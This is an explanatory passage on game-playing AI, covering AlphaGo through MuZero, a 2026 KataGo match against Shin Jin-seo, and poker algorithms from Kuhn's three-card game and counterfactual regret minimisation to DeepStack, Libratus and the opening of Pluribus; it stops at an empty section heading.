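In October 2015, AlphaGo played a formal match against Fan Hui, the European champion, and won 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap before, and people had expected that to take at least another ten years. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Even so, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

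Fan held the professional rank of 2 dan, on a scale that goes up to 9. AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol, had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, in a match with a prize of a million dollars. Since the Fan match, DeepMind had enlarged the networks and trained the value network on quick games played by the whole program, including its search, and had repeated this process several times.

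Two moves from the match became famous. The first was move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals considered such a move too far from the side to be worth playing. According to DeepMind, the network trained on human games had estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a person would choose it. The selection rule gives almost no bonus to a move with such a low prior probability P, so AlphaGo can only have settled on it because the positions it led to kept scoring well.

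Lee's one win came in the fourth game. His 78th move, a wedge between Black's stones in the centre, was about as improbable by the same measure. AlphaGo answered badly and eventually resigned. The selection rule probably helps explain this too, since a search that relies on such a network spends little time on replies the network rates as unlikely. The network's estimates were learned from human play, and here they may have led the search to overlook a strong human move.

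Five games against one player are weak evidence that a program is reliably better than every human player. Stronger evidence came in January 2017, when a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Later that year, AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in a match.

### AlphaGo Zero: learning without human games

AlphaGo still owed its first lessons to people. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a successor that did without them. AlphaGo Zero has a single network that receives the stones on the board, along with the most recent positions, and produces both a probability for every move and a value. It plays no rollouts. Training begins with random settings and repeats a loop:

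1. The program plays games against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before every move with the current network as its guide.
2. It saves each position together with the share of visits that the search gave to each move and, once the game is over, the result.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the visit shares and its value comes closer to the result. The new network then guides the search in the next round of games.

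The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network that guides it. The network learns to predict the moves the search will choose, so it gains some of the benefit of searching and gives the next search a better starting point. The results of finished games supply outside information, without which the network and the search could agree and both be wrong.

Training reduces a quantity called the *loss*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

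loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, π is the set of visit shares, and p is the set of the network's move probabilities. To calculate π · log p, you multiply each move's visit share by the logarithm of its probability and add up the products. The last term penalises large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ, which discourages memorising. Its constant c is unrelated to the one in the selection rule.

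Suppose there are two legal moves, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5 and predicts a value of 0.2. In the search, 70% of the visits go to the first move, and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the second is 0.693. If training raised the predicted value to 1 and changed the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the first term would drop to zero and the second to 0.611. The second term can't go lower, because the search divided its visits between the two moves.

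To vary its self-play games, the program chose each of the first 30 moves at random, with probability proportional to how often its search had visited the move, instead of always playing the most visited one. It also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it would occasionally examine a move the network had rated as unlikely. A new network took over the self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 trial games against the current best.

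In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match played at the time limits used in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's special-purpose chips, while its opponent used 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

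DeepMind had also redesigned the network, so the 100–0 score does not by itself show that human games had been holding AlphaGo back. When the team tested the changes separately, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. For a fairer comparison, the team trained the new design on human moves. That player was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in strength within 24 hours.

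Search also remained essential. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 on DeepMind's scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, its network played whichever move it gave the highest probability and was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in an order that partly resembled the way people learn it. After three hours of training it chased captures greedily, as beginners do, and by 19 hours it grasped territory and which groups would survive. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. But it was late to understand ladders, long chases across the board that human players learn about in their first lessons. People may learn ladders early because they are easy to explain in words, whereas a program that learns only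 from results has to work them out over dozens of moves.

Starting with an untrained network can slow learning, because its values are close to random and give the first searches little guidance. Wang and colleagues added rollouts and other older search techniques for only the first few rounds of training, in small versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, and got stronger players in all three games.

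DeepMind (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with other "structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. David Silver later argued that learning from experience could lead to general intelligence.

### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Go suits this kind of network unusually well because the rules are the same everywhere on the board and rotating a position doesn't change its value. Chess suits it less well because pawns move in only one direction, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and many games end in a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, tested whether the loop would also work in chess.

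AlphaZero simplified AlphaGo Zero in some respects. It did not use symmetry, it predicted the average result to allow for draws, and it updated a single network continuously without trial matches between old and new versions. Apart from the amount of random noise, the settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go. The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess could not play Go.

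Each finished program played 100 games against a strong opponent, with one minute for each move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Self-play games in training | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million | 34 hours |

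In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training, but 5,000 of Google's chips were playing the training games at once. A single chip would have taken about five years to play the chess training games.

AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Minimax search passes a single score up the tree, so one position that the network badly overrates can decide the move. AlphaZero instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which averages over many positions, so errors in different directions tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues think this averaging may help AlphaZero cope with mistakes in its network's estimates.

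The chess result started an argument about the match conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that a fixed minute per move prevented Stockfish from choosing when to spend more time. He also complained that the version was a year old and that the one gigabyte of memory DeepMind had allowed it for storing analysed positions was far too little for a program running 64 threads. The two programs also ran on different kinds of hardware, so nobody could say that they had equal resources. The researchers said they had chosen the settings to match those of computer chess tournaments.

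DeepMind answered with a longer match, published in *Science* in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had more memory than before. Of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It took 57% of the available points, down from 64% in the first match. The critics seem to have been right that the original conditions favored AlphaZero, but it was still the stronger player.

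The preprint also suggested that alpha-beta search might not be the best method for chess after all. At the time, alpha-beta programs with neural networks were weaker than those with faster, hand-written evaluations. That changed in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small neural network, and chess programmers have since continued to use both kinds of search.

### MuZero: learning a model of the rules

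AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to compute which position follows from each move it considers. A robot or a factory controller usually has no such exact description of its surroundings. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules in the search with a trained network.

The first part of MuZero's network converts an observation, such as a Go board or a video game screen, into a list of numbers. A second part takes this list and a possible move, and produces a new list and a predicted reward. A third part predicts move probabilities and a value from any such list. The program can therefore search many moves ahead without working out the actual board positions. In training, it predicts five steps forward along a game it has already played, and the loss compares its predictions with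 the actual rewards, the choices of the search and the results. The numbers only have to contain what is useful for predicting rewards, values and moves, so they don't have to describe the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Each search in training took about a tenth of a second, but its learned model of Go was good enough to support searches a hundred times as long. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, where earlier planning programs had done badly. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go and brought no gain beyond about 100 simulations, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate. The model was also deterministic, with a single outcome for each move. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the method does not directly address games such as poker.

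MuZero did without the rules of these games only in its search. It played all its training games in a program that enforced the rules and reported the winner. The program also supplied a list of legal moves at the start of each search. Further down the search tree MuZero had no such list, but it soon stopped predicting illegal moves because none appeared in its training games.

### What people still supplied

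The amount of Go and chess knowledge that people wrote into these systems fell steadily.

| System | Human games in training | Rules available to the search | Other knowledge of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 30 million positions | All | Hand-designed descriptions of the board and of local patterns |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | All | The grid, its symmetries and a scoring method |
| AlphaZero | None | All | The grid, and the typical length of a game and number of legal moves |
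| MuZero | None | Legal moves in the current position only | A grid-shaped input and recent positions |

TD-Gammon belongs higher in this table than its reputation suggests. Silver and colleagues point out that the earlier self-play programs for backgammon, chess and checkers all relied on human-designed inputs.

The rules given to AlphaGo Zero included choices about how to score a game and when to end it. Human players stop when they agree that the borders are settled, and the usual counting methods assume this. A program that begins with random moves may stop at any point. DeepMind therefore trained it with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives an exact result for any position, and used ordinary Chinese rules for its matches. It also ended any game that reached 722 moves.

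For all four systems, people also chose the network design, many of the search settings and the goal. In Go, the goal was to win by any margin, so a half-point win earned the same +1 as a 50-point win. AlphaGo therefore often gave up points when it was ahead if that made the win safer. Commentators at first took some of these moves for mistakes. With the same network design and training loop, a reward based on the size of the win would have produced a different style of play.

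### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

KataGo, a free program that learns by a more efficient version of the AlphaGo Zero loop, is the strongest Go program in the world according to The Korea Times. In July 2026 it played three games in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, to mark ten years since Lee's match. Shin won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor, which Korea JoongAng Daily puts at roughly 18 points. Some headlines left out the handicap, including IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, although the article explains it.

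| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Both of Shin's winning margins were smaller than his head start. In the game he lost, his estimated chance of winning had risen above 99% before he made a mistake in one corner. The time limits also favoured him, giving him five hours and then 30 seconds for each move, while KataGo had to make every move within 20 seconds.

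Shin said that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", since it took no desperate risks even when it was behind. This may be because self-play trains a program against an opponent as good as itself. Traps don't work against such an opponent, so training does little to encourage them, even though a tired human might fall for one.

Researchers have found special attacks that beat KataGo without a handicap, but Shin said before the match that ordinary play could not win an even game. Some analysts had thought a human might need as many as six handicap stones. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, credited the narrower gap to ten years of training with AI. He thought even three stones would have been difficult without it. Shin said afterwards that he was still not confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

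## Two-player poker: bluffing, regret and Libratus

Shin Jin-seo and KataGo could both see every stone on the board, but poker players can't see each other's cards, so the search methods that work for chess and Go fail in poker. The value of calling a bet depends on which cards your opponent is likely to hold. The bet is evidence about those cards, but to judge how strong that evidence is, you need to know how often your opponent bets with weak cards. A sensible opponent decides how often to do that by considering how often you call.

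### Kuhn's three-card poker

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, published by the mathematician Harold Kuhn in 1950, works out every equilibrium of a poker game with only three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Anna and Ben each put one unit into the pot and draw one card. Anna acts first and either passes or bets one more unit. If she passes, Ben can pass too or bet. A player who faces a bet either calls, by matching it, or folds and loses the pot. If both players pass, or one calls the other's bet, the higher card wins. The winner gains two units after a call and one unit otherwise.

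Nobody should call with the 1 or fold the 3, and Ben should always bet the 3 if Anna passes. Kuhn also showed that Anna loses nothing by passing whenever she holds the 2, and that Ben loses nothing by passing with the 2 after she passes. That leaves five decisions to work out.

| Decision | Probability in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Anna bets with the 3 | *g*, which can be anything from 0 to 1 |
| Anna bets with the 1 | *g*/3 |
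| Anna passes with the 2, then calls Ben's bet | 1/3 + *g*/3 |
| Ben bets with the 1 after Anna passes | 1/3 |
| Ben calls Anna's bet with the 2 | 1/3 |

Betting with the 1 is a bluff, since the 1 can't win if the other player calls. Suppose Anna holds the 2 and passes, and Ben bets. He is equally likely to have drawn the 1 or the 3. He always bets the 3, so if he bets a third of his 1s, one bet in four is a bluff. If Anna calls, she wins two units a quarter of the time and otherwise loses two, for an average loss of one unit, the same as if she folds. If Ben bluffed more often, she would do better by always calling, and if he bluffed less often, by always folding.

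Ben's calls limit Anna's bluffs in the same way. If she bets with the 1 and he holds the 3, she loses two units. If he holds the 2, she loses two when he calls and wins one when he folds, so she breaks even on average if he calls a third of the time. Her bluff then loses an average of one unit across both cards, the same as she would lose by passing.

The simplest equilibrium to check is the one with *g* = 0, in which Anna always passes at first. All six deals are equally likely.

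| Anna's card | Ben's card | What happens | Anna's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Both pass | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | Ben bets and Anna folds | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | Ben bluffs a third of the time, and Anna calls a third of his bluffs | +2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | Ben bets, and Anna calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | Ben bluffs a third of the time, and Anna always calls | +4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | Both pass | +1 |

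The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18. Anna loses an average of one unit every 18 hands, whatever the value of *g*. Kuhn thought her disadvantage probably came from having to act first.

If Ben never bluffed, Anna could fold every 2 when he bets and bet every 3 herself, turning her equilibrium loss of 1/18 of a unit per hand into a gain of 1/18. If he bluffed with every 1, she could call every time and pass with the 3 to let him bluff, winning 1/6 of a unit per hand. When a game's two seats are unequal, researchers measure exploitability from the equilibrium result, so it is 1/9 for never bluffing and 2/9 for always bluffing.

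The case for bluffing depends entirely on the payoffs, not on a wish to deceive, as Kuhn showed by changing the size of the bet. When Ben bluffs and Anna folds the 2, he wins one unit instead of losing one, a gain of two. When she has the 3, he loses the extra amount he bet. If the bet is at least two units, bluffing can't raise his average winnings even against an opponent who always folds the 2, and in Kuhn's solution for such bets neither player bluffs.

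Anna would play badly if she used minimax here. When she holds the 2, the worst case is that Ben has the 3, so she would fold to every bet and Ben could bluff with every 1. She also can't assign a fixed value to the position and reuse it, because the value of calling depends on how often Ben would bet with the 1, even when he is holding the 3. Her own hands are connected in the same way. Ben has a reason to call her bets with the 2 only because she sometimes bets with the 1, and those calls win her extra when she has the 3.

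Programs also learn to bluff without anyone teaching them. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, trained two programs against each other for 100,000 games of a small poker variant. One used reinforcement learning, and the other used counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind most strong poker programs. Both often raised with weak cards. The regret-based program did so more often, but each program's bluffs made the opponent fold at about the same rate. Neither program had fully converged, so some of these raises may have been mistakes that the researchers' definition counted as bluffs.

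### Regret matching

Kuhn could solve his game by hand, but full-sized poker needs a method that a computer can repeat billions of times. *Regret matching* is a simple rule for improving a strategy through repeated play. After each round, the player works out how much better or worse each action would have done than the one taken, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its *regret*. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. If no regret is positive, the player chooses at random.

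In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If you play rock and your opponent plays paper, you score −1. Rock's regret is 0 because it is the move you played. Paper would have tied, scoring 1 more, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won, scoring 2 more, so its regret is 2. In the next round, you play each move with probability proportional to its regret: 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors.

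Say you then play scissors and lose to rock. Rock would have been 1 better and paper 2 better, so the totals become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors. Your next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, in the same order.

If two players both follow this rule, their current strategies may never settle. When one plays a lot of rock, the other builds up regret for not playing paper and shifts toward it, which makes scissors attractive, and then rock again. But the *average* of each player's strategies over time approaches an equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors means playing each action a third of the time.

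To see why, suppose Anna and Ben have played many rounds of a zero-sum game, Anna has won an average of *u* per round, and each player's average regret (total regret divided by the number of rounds) is at most a small number *e*. Anna's low regret means that no fixed strategy would have earned her more than *u* + *e* per round against the mixture of strategies Ben used. Because Anna's winnings are Ben's losses, his low regret means that no fixed strategy of his would have held her below *u* − *e* against the mixture she used. So Anna's average strategy guarantees her at least *u* − *e*, and Ben's holds her to at most *u* + *e*. Neither can gain more than 2*e* by switching strategies, and as *e* shrinks to zero their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

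With regret matching, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. Cutting this bound to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many rounds.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret matching is impractical for poker if each complete plan for the game counts as a single action, because there are far too many plans. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta published *counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, which keeps separate regrets for each decision point. A decision point is defined by what the player can see when choosing, which is their own cards, any shared cards and the betting so far. They proved that if the average regret at every decision point goes to zero, so does the player's average regret for the whole game.

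CFR starts with random play and repeatedly goes through the game tree. At each decision point *I* it updates the regret *R* of each action *a*:

R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + w(I) × [v(I, a) − v(I)]

Here v(I, a) is the player's expected result from always choosing *a* at that point, and v(I) is the expected result from the current mix of actions. The weight w(I) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead there. It is "counterfactual" because it leaves out the player's own choices, as if the player had been trying to reach that point. Regret matching then sets the probabilities for the next pass.

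In three-card poker, suppose Anna has passed with the 2 and Ben has bet. On the first pass through the tree, both players choose every action with probability 1/2. Each deal has a probability of 1/6, and Ben bets half the time with either the 1 or the 3, so each case has a weight of 1/12, or 1/6 together. Calling wins two units if Ben has the 1 and loses two if he has the 3, for an average of 0. Folding gives −1, so choosing between them with equal probability gives −1/2. The regret for calling is therefore 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and the regret for folding is −1/12. On the next pass, Anna always calls here. If Ben responds over later passes by bluffing less, calling becomes less profitable and its regret falls again.

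The final strategy is the average of the strategies from all the passes. At each decision point, the average gives more weight to passes in which the player was more likely to reach that point.

### Cepheus and limit hold'em

Two-player limit hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size, was the first competitively played poker game on which this method succeeded. A program called Polaris had already beaten a team of professionals at it in 2008. In January 2015 Michael Bowling and three colleagues at Alberta announced in *Science* that their program Cepheus had "essentially" solved the game, which has more than 10¹³ decision points. They used a faster version of CFR.

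A perfectly adapted opponent could win at most 0.000986 big blinds per hand from Cepheus on average, or about one big blind in a thousand hands. (A big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.) Poker results depend so much on luck that a person could play Cepheus for a lifetime without gathering enough evidence to show that it was beatable. The game is "essentially solved" in this sense, though it does not have an exact solution as checkers does.

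Researchers usually measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750, because players take turns putting in the big blind (1,000) and the small blind (500). Professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizable. The highest possible win rate against Cepheus is about 1.

### Simplifying no-limit hold'em

In the no-limit game, a player can bet any whole number of chips up to their entire stack, which raises the number of decision points to about 10¹⁶¹. CFR can't visit them all even once. For almost 20 years, researchers instead solved a smaller game that resembled the real one, a method called *abstraction*.

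Such a program might consider only bets in multiples of $100, and treat an opponent's bet of $101 as $100. It might also group similar hands, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush. Brown and Sandholm, the two computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University who built Libratus, note in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that even this small distinction can decide games at the highest level. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* that the usual methods group hands by how they may turn out and ignore how they developed, and that programs played better when the groups took account of both.

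In 2015 an abstraction-based program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 0.091 big blinds per hand. Such programs may have had much greater weaknesses than that loss suggests. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of four of them using a method that looks up a program's probabilities and searches for profitable replies. The method beat each program by more than 3 big blinds per hand, four times what the program would have lost by folding every time. Human opponents can't look up a program's probabilities, so they have to find such weaknesses through play.

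### Why a poker subgame can't be solved alone

A chess program doesn't need a plan for the whole game because it can analyze the current position without considering how it arose. The poker equivalent would be to work out a detailed strategy only for the part of the game the program has reached, called a *subgame*. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to show why this is difficult.

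Anna tosses a coin and only she sees the result. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her $0.50 if it landed heads and loses her $0.50 if it landed tails, or she can play on. If she plays on, Ben guesses how the coin landed. She loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong.

If Ben always guesses heads, Anna sells every head and plays every tail, and averages $0.75. If he always guesses tails, she plays every head and sells every tail, and averages $0.25. His best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Anna then gains an average of $0.50 on heads and loses an average of $0.50 on tails, whether she plays or sells, so her overall average is zero.

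If the sale values are reversed, so that tails earns $0.50 and heads loses $0.50, Ben should guess heads 75% of the time. The guessing game is the same as before, and Ben guesses only when Anna has not sold the coin. But he still needs to know what a sale would have been worth, because that determines which coins she keeps for the guessing game.

One shortcut is to assume that the opponent has followed the strategy the program expected. Brown and Sandholm call this *unsafe* subgame solving, and it can leave the program worse off. Say the program expects Anna to play on with three-quarters of her heads and half of her tails. When she plays on, 60% of the coins would then be heads, so Ben does best by always guessing heads. But Anna can switch to selling her heads and playing on only with tails, which earns her an average of $0.75. In Brown and Sandholm's example, even her best response to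 Ben's original rough strategy would have earned her only $0.50, so solving the subgame made him worse off.

*Safe* subgame solving adds an imaginary choice for the opponent at the start of the subgame. For each hand Anna could hold, she can either enter the subgame or take the amount she could have won with that hand against Ben's old strategy. In the coin game, those amounts are $0 for heads and $0.50 for tails. If Ben's new strategy were always to guess heads, Anna would enter with tails and win $1, so the solver must find a better strategy. The strategy it finds gives her no more with any hand than the old one did, so it can't be more exploitable. But it may be no better, since the old strategy is also a possible solution.

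### DeepStack and Libratus

Two programs used this kind of search to beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em within a few weeks of each other. DeepStack came mainly from the University of Alberta and Charles University in Prague, and Libratus from Carnegie Mellon.

DeepStack doesn't store a strategy for the whole game. Each time it has to act, it solves the situation again from the current cards and bets. To do this safely, it keeps a list of the probabilities that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has acted, and a list of upper limits on what the opponent could expect to win with each hand. After choosing an action, it updates both lists and discards the rest of the strategy. Because it starts from the actual bets, it doesn't have to round a $101 bet to $100.

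DeepStack usually looks ahead to the end of the current betting round and then uses neural networks to estimate values, much as AlphaZero does. AlphaZero's network takes only the position as input, while DeepStack's take the size of the pot, the shared cards and the probability of every possible hand for both players. They output a separate value for each hand a player could have. The team trained the two main networks without human games, using about 11 million random poker situations that a computer had already solved approximately.

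Moravčík and colleagues proved that DeepStack's exploitability stays below

k₁ε + k₂/√T

if it considers every possible bet. Here ε is the largest error in the networks' values, T is the number of passes of CFR, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better networks and longer calculation therefore both reduce the risk. In practice DeepStack considered only folding, calling, two or three sizes of bet, and betting everything. This cut the search to about 10⁷ decision points, which one graphics card could solve in under five seconds, but the guarantee no longer applied.

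Libratus began with a complete strategy, which Brown and Sandholm call its *blueprint*, for a simplified version of the game. It computed the blueprint in advance by playing against itself using a version of CFR that samples parts of the game tree. This version also often skips actions with very negative regret, which made it three times as fast. The blueprint treated every hand separately in the first two betting rounds but grouped hands together in later rounds. In the last round, it sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups.

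During a match, Libratus followed the blueprint only in the early rounds. From the third betting round, or earlier if the remaining game was small enough, it solved a more detailed version of the subgame, treating every hand separately. If an opponent chose a bet size it had not considered, Libratus added that bet and solved the subgame again.

Researchers had known about safe subgame solving for three years, but in head-to-head play it had done worse than the unsafe kind because its strategies were too cautious. Libratus relaxed the requirements by using estimates of what an opponent's hand was worth, where earlier methods had used upper limits. Brown and Sandholm proved that if these estimates are wrong by at most Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that changing the subgame strategy could achieve. Libratus also relaxed the requirements for hands that no sensible opponent would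 still be holding. For example, a player should immediately fold a 2 and a 7 of different suits, the worst starting hand, so a strategy can let an opponent win slightly more with it in a late subgame, as long as keeping it remains a mistake.

The last part of Libratus repaired the blueprint overnight. It used the bets opponents had made during the day to choose branches missing from the program's simplified game, then computed strategies for them. If the professionals found a bet size that Libratus handled badly, they might not be able to exploit it for long.

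### The two matches

| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 7 November to 12 December 2016 | 11 to 30 January 2017 |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | Four leading specialists in the two-player game |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Prizes | C$5,000, C$2,500 and C$1,250 for the top three | A pool of $200,000 |
| Program's win rate, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | 492 ± 220, or 486 ± 40 after adjusting for luck | 147 |

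The ranges for DeepStack are 95% confidence intervals. To adjust for luck, the team used DeepStack's own value estimates to calculate how much each deal had helped or hurt a player, and subtracted this from the result. Inaccurate estimates make the adjustment less effective but don't bias it towards either side. The adjustment shrank the uncertainty from 220 to 40, which would otherwise have required about 30 times as many hands.

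DeepStack's opponents are the weak point of its evidence. The team asked each of them to play 3,000 hands, but only 11 did. Only three players could win prizes, so the others had little reason to finish or to concentrate. Two of the 11 lost at a rate of about 1,000, more than they would have lost by folding every hand. DeepStack beat ten of the 11 by a statistically significant margin. The eleventh, who did best, lost at an estimated 70 ± 119, so it is unclear which of the two was stronger. After DeepStack's results had appeared, Brown and Sandholm wrote that no program before Libratus had beaten *top* human players at this game.

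Libratus faced stronger opponents for much longer. The Gradient's *Libratus* reports that it won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with 99.98% statistical significance. This implies a standard error of roughly 4 big blinds per 100 hands and a plausible range of about 7 to 22.5. Even the bottom of that range is more than professionals consider a good win rate. This is much better evidence of superhuman play than Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov, although it comes from one contest against four people.

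The professionals also had some disadvantages. According to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017), Libratus ran on the Bridges supercomputer, while DeepStack needed only one graphics card during play. Libratus's opponents were also studying a program that kept changing because of its overnight repairs. Kasparov had complained about something similar when IBM's team altered Deep Blue between games, but an algorithm chose and made Libratus's repairs. It is hard to call the repairs unfair, because a human team can also discuss its opponent overnight.

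DeepStack's win rate was more than three times Libratus's, but their opponents were so different that the rates don't show which program was stronger. The rates don't measure exploitability either. The method that had beaten older programs by thousands of units lost to DeepStack by more than 350, which is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the older programs' obvious weaknesses. A more thorough search might still find other weaknesses.

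### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) considers the main attraction of equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games to be the guarantee that you won't lose on average if you play both seats equally often. In Kuhn's game, you lose on average at most 1/18 of a unit per hand in Anna's seat and win at least 1/18 in Ben's. You don't need to know anything about the other player, and they can know your strategy as long as they can't see your cards or predict your random choices.

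An equilibrium strategy may still win very little from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each action a third of the time breaks even against someone who almost always plays rock, while playing paper would win nearly every round. Equilibrium players do better in poker because some mistakes lose money against any reasonable strategy. If Ben calls a bet with the 1, he loses an extra unit regardless of Anna's betting strategy.

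Other mistakes lose nothing against an equilibrium player. If Ben never bluffs, an equilibrium Anna still loses 1/18 of a unit per hand, as she would against a perfect opponent. Ben does equally well bluffing with the 1 or passing when she calls at the equilibrium rate, so she gains nothing if he bluffs too often or too rarely. To profit from his habit, she has to leave her equilibrium strategy and fold every 2 when he bets.

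That exposes her in turn. Suppose Anna now bets every 3 and passes with a 1 or 2, folding if Ben bets. If Ben never bluffs, this earns her 1/9 of a unit per hand more than equilibrium play. But if he notices and starts betting whenever she passes, while folding anything but the 3 when she bets, she loses 1/3 of a unit per hand, six times her equilibrium loss. Whether the adjustment is worth making depends on how sure she is of Ben's habits and how quickly he could change them.

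DeepStack played the same strategy against all 33 of its opponents. Libratus studied its opponents' bets, but used them to repair its own blueprint strategy.

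## Six-player poker: Pluribus

An equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average in two-player poker, but not in six-player poker. Nobody knows how to compute an equilibrium for a six-player game as large as hold'em, either. Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019 without any proof that its strategy was close to an equilibrium.

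### What changes with a third player

Suppose Anna, Ben and a third player, Carla, each show heads or tails at the same time. If one of them differs from the other two, the odd one out pays each of the others one unit. If all three choose at random with equal probability, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. Now suppose Ben and Carla both show heads every time, without having agreed to do so. Anna, who still chooses at random, is the odd one out in half the rounds and pays two units each time, so she loses an average of one unit per round. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because if Anna plays her equilibrium strategy, Ben can't make her average result worse by departing from his.

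Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, use the Lemonade Stand Game to show a different problem: when more than two players independently choose equilibrium strategies, the result may not be an equilibrium. In the game, players simultaneously choose points on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from any other player. If the ring is a clock face, three players are in equilibrium when they are four hours apart, whether at 12, 4 and 8, at 1, 5 and 9, or at any other rotation. Suppose Anna takes 12 from the first of these, Ben takes 5 from the second, and Carla takes 10 from a third (2, 6 and 10). Anna and Carla are then only two hours apart, and Anna would do better at half past one, three and a half hours from both rivals. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy for one side is in equilibrium with any equilibrium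 strategy for the other.

Finding an equilibrium is also much harder. Nobody has an efficient method even for two-player games in which the players' gains and losses don't cancel out. Adding a dummy player who absorbs the difference turns such a game into a three-player zero-sum game, so three-player zero-sum games must be at least as hard. The best algorithms that always find an equilibrium work only for games with a handful of strategies per player.

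Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method behind Libratus, loses its main guarantee in six-player poker. The proof that two players' average strategies approach an equilibrium relies on one player's winnings being the other's losses. With six players, one player's winnings come from five opponents, and low regret for everyone no longer implies an equilibrium. CFR still guarantees that each player does about as well over time as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same play by the others, but this guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover opponents who play differently. Brown and Sandholm therefore set a practical goal of consistently beating elite professionals.

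### The blueprint

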